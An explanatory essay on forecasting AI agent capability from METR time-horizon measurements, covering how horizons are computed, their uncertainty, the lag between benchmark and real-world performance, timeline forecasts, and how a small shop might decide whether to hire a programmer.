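People also change their behaviour once they trust a system. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful change in 1% of jobs and the programmers catch 90% of these, so a harmful change gets through in 0.1% of jobs. After months of good proposals, the programmers may read less carefully and catch only half. Five times as many harmful changes would then reach customers, although the agent is no worse. The shop can watch for this by occasionally inserting a faulty change on purpose and by having a second person check a random sample of approved changes every week.

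Software updates limit the evidence too. If the shop handles 100 complaints a week and its supplier replaces the model every four weeks, even a perfect record covers only 400 complaints per version, which rules out only failure rates above 0.75%. To claim more, the shop has to combine versions and assume they are alike. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for a precise comparison. The pooled record gives a good estimate of past performance, but a bad update could go months without changing it much. Waymo therefore evaluates each new version separately before release. The shop can do the same on a small scale by running each new model on a week of complaints, without acting on its output, before switching over.

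## Turn a trend in test results into a forecast

If the shop tries every new model on a week of complaints, it will have about a dozen results within a year. It could use them to decide whether to hire another programmer or wait for a better agent. Percentage scores are hard to extrapolate because they can't rise above 100, and a ten-point gain may be a small improvement on one part of the scale and a large one on another. Forecasters therefore often use the time horizon, usually the length of task that a model completes half the time. It has no upper limit and has grown steadily enough to extrapolate. It is harder to work out what a horizon on test tasks implies about ordinary work.

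### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest took about 30 hours. METR still uses their method:

1. Skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, attempt the tasks. The length *t* of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would.
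2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task.
4. METR plots each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a line for steady doubling.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the probability of success is one half, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the first study, the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth of the horizon for 50%, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.86. With the same β, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 5.4-hour tasks and 42% of tasks that take a 40-hour week.

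The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of the tasks at about its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

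METR computes error bars by drawing random samples from its own tasks and attempts, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculating the horizon each time. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

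### The growth rate is firmer than the horizon

If every task took people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic timing error could plausibly make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

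An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times for the November tasks are also mostly estimates. If METR overestimates how long the longest tasks take people, the newest models look more capable than they are and progress looks faster than it is.

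The doubling time also depends on which tasks and years the forecaster includes. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. With the revised tasks, the estimate was 196 days for models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over two years, the horizon would grow 13-fold at the 196-day rate and nearly 300-fold at the 89-day rate.

Some doublings may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimates from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain part of the apparent speed-up in 2024, when the best models crossed that range. It can't explain the fast growth of 2026, because all the leading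 models were well past that range by then.

A forecast from early 2026 shows that the trend is useful but noisy. In January Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range from 15 to 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But METR's November figure was 27 hours, very close to the forecast. If the February estimate had been exact, doubling every 3.6 months would have led to about 70 hours by November. Either that estimate was too high, or the new tasks are harder for their length. The January forecast was a better guide than the latest model's result because it was based on years of results.

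Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon has to double 2.6 times to reach 167 hours. It would reach that length on test tasks in September 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in mid-2028 if growth returns to one doubling every seven months.

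### Is real work harder, or is progress on it slower?

A lower success rate in deployment affects a forecast very differently from slower improvement there, and Kwa and colleagues tested for both. They scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, resources were limited, or the surroundings changed during the work. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But success on the messier half improved about as fast as on the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau.

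Two other checks also gave no sign of slower progress. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports, horizons doubled faster than on METR's tasks, although this may be because the human time estimates for its easier bugs were too short. On a few of METR's own software changes, agents did about as well as expected from their horizons, provided that task length was measured by the time an outside contractor needed. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

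Kwa and colleagues say that their checks could detect large differences in trend but can't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to replace software engineers. A more basic limit is that a program scored even the messiest of these tasks, so the messiness result applies to hard tasks that can be simulated rather than to open deployment.

### A fixed lag and a growing one

Suppose that horizons in deployment are always ten times shorter than in tests. (The numbers here are invented, apart from METR's 27 hours and 3.6 months.) Ten is 2 multiplied by itself 3.3 times, so the lag is

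3.6 × log₂ 10 ≈ 12 months,

whatever the horizon. Now suppose instead that deployment horizons are ten times shorter today but double only every 7.2 months.

| Horizon | Reached in tests | In deployment, always ten times shorter | In deployment, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | Today | After 12 months (lag 12) | After 24 months (lag 24) |
| 270 hours | After 12 months | After 24 months (lag 12) | After 48 months (lag 36) |

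A single comparison today can't distinguish the two patterns, because the gap is tenfold in both. Under the first it would stay tenfold, while under the second it would grow to about 18-fold after six months and 32-fold after a year. A company that wants to know which pattern it faces has to measure both horizons at least twice, preferably a year or more apart, because the six-month difference could easily fall within METR's error bars.

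The choice between the two patterns matters a lot for long tasks. If AI reaches a one-month horizon on tests in September 2027, deployment would follow in September 2028 under the first pattern and in mid-2030 under the second.

### Which pattern the evidence favours

METR's patch reviews hint that the gap is growing. The share of patches that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, but METR doesn't consider this robust. Even a robust difference in points would be hard to interpret. Suppose that all tasks take an hour, and that the horizon for acceptable work is always a tenth of the horizon for passing the tests. METR's curve, with β at 0.86, then gives:

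| Horizon for passing tests | Passes the tests | People accept it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| 1 hour | 50% | 12% | 38 points |
| 10 hours | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| 100 hours | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

The gap in points widens and then narrows, even though the lag stays the same. A widening gap may only mean that the models have not yet reached the stage where it narrows.

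Results on paid freelance work suggest the opposite. The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. On the same curve, that increase would require a horizon nearly 50 times longer. All-or-nothing marking might make the curve steeper, and with a β of 1.5 the horizon would need to be only nine times longer. The horizon in METR's trend grows roughly tenfold a year, so progress on these projects has probably kept up with progress on METR's tasks.

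The best argument for a growing lag uses the AI companies' own data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates of time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about agents doing their staff's work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, and reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June.

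Those ratios are hard to use for several reasons. Naam reconstructed the METR-style horizons from Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, so they are not METR's measurements. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. If a fifth of the staff's requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. The gap looks smaller at 50%. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

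Even that tenfold gap may partly reflect whose hours are counted. METR's contractors don't know the code, while OpenAI's researchers do. If OpenAI counts its researchers' time, most of the gap could arise because the contractors take 5 to 18 times as long. But that difference couldn't make the gap grow. METR's trend couldn't have tripled the gap by itself either. Even if the internal horizon hadn't changed since June, a test horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have widened the gap only 2.6-fold in five months. Some of the tripling must come from how Naam or the forecasts he criticises estimated the test horizon.

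For work that somebody else has specified, the evidence leans towards a roughly fixed lag, mainly because the freelance results have risen so fast. Nobody has a long enough series to tell which pattern holds for work that is mostly judgement. A forecaster should calculate dates under both patterns and treat the gap between the dates as part of the uncertainty.

### Forecast the benchmark, then add the gaps

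Another method is to list what the benchmark leaves out and estimate how long AI will take to achieve each item. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used this method in 2025. The group first predicted when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks of about eight hours each. It then added time for what such an AI would still need before it could replace an AI company's programmers, such as the ability to handle large codebases, the ability to work without quick feedback, and a low enough running cost.

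Suppose AI masters the benchmark in June 2027, and three gaps remain that will take 3, 4 and 6 months to close. If developers have to close them one after another, the forecast is July 2028. If they can work on all three at once, it is December 2027. AI that speeds up research would bring both dates forward. Leaving a gap off the list makes the forecast too early, because no time is added for it. A selection diagram with a missing mark has the same weakness, but with this method critics can at least see which number to dispute.

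The group's forecasts have since moved later and then earlier again. In the original scenario, AI took over AI research in 2027. By August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50%. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such an AI was likely to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

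Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that much by November. They then tried several methods:

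| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to work on | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Run their full model, keeping only the runs that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

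The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these methods rely on data from the same few months at one company. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Most importantly, METR's estimate was about well-specified tasks, while replacing researchers requires judgement about which tasks to specify. The forecast may still be right, since faster progress on well-specified tasks could help developers improve AI's judgement, but the speed-up at Anthropic doesn't test whether it would.

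These forecasts also depend heavily on whether each doubling takes less time than the last. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon never becomes infinite. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings take a total of 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in three years. If each takes 5% less, it becomes infinite in six years. A few noisy data points can't distinguish these rates. Thomas Kwa, writing on METR's website in January 2026, noted that this setting could move the group's forecast date for an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

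### The dispute over the METR graph

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's plot of horizons over time has too much influence. Researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly share the plot, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large part of the world's office workers. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

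The graph is weak evidence about how AI would perform in jobs, and METR warns against making that inference. An eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in a day than to a day's work by someone who knows the project. Most jobs also involve other people and produce work that a program can't score.

Kwa's list of limits goes further than many critics do:

- Horizons differ enormously between fields. They were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. For making coffee in the physical world, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about two minutes.
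- Length doesn't always predict difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success, and Kwa doesn't know why.
- Because developers also train on automatically graded tasks, a test that doesn't overstate real performance has to be more realistic than their training tasks, which is hard to achieve.
- Twice the horizon doesn't mean twice the automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out.
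- METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that last months require working with others. Nobody has defined how much help from a manager an AI with a three-year horizon would get.

Kwa still stands by the long-run slope and the rough date it implies for a one-month horizon, about 2030, though growth has since been faster than that slope. The critics' arguments about what a horizon means have therefore been more persuasive than their expectation that the trend would break. Anyone who used the graph in early 2025 to predict better programming agents would have done well, erring mainly by expecting too little. Predicting the number of office jobs would have required several more assumptions that can't be drawn from the graph.

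### Missing ability and slow adoption

Economic effects can trail test scores because agents can't yet do the whole job, or because they can but few firms use them. Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics supports the first explanation. WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning problems, showed no such acceleration, although Epoch AI has too little early data to be sure. Models take that test without outside tools, a set-up that recent training has not focused on. If abilities outside the well-practised areas grow more slowly, agents will take longer to become capable of many jobs.

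AI companies can help separate the two explanations, because their staff have the newest models and strong reasons to use them. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up costs of as much as $23,000 a day using coding agents. Slow adoption can hardly explain why OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks. In September OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days. That announcement is compatible with the failure rate, because an agent that can complete some long tasks may still fail often.

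Even an agent that everyone uses speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of her time writing code, and an agent makes that part five times faster. Her work now takes 60% + 8% = 68% as long, so she gets about 1.5 times as much done. If the agent wrote code instantly, she would still get only about 1.7 times as much done. Similarly, OpenAI reports that its staff write code faster and run more experiments, but says its overall research progress probably won't keep pace with those measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

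Outside the AI companies, adoption takes longer because firms have to give agents access to their systems, decide who answers for mistakes, and reorganise the work around them. Suppose agents could do 40% of all software repairs, but firms use them for only a tenth of those, or 4% of the total. If firms started using them for half of the repairs they can do, their share would rise to 20% without any improvement in the models. The original 4% greatly understates what the agents can do, and a forecaster who mistook the rise to 20% for progress in ability would expect far too much of the next model.

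A forecast for the whole economy therefore needs separate estimates of ability and use. The shop decides how much it uses the agent, so to decide whether to hire another programmer, it mainly needs to know how the agent's ability to resolve the complaints it receives is changing. If the share of complaints the agent resolves has barely changed over several model updates while public scores kept rising, the shop should hire the programmer.
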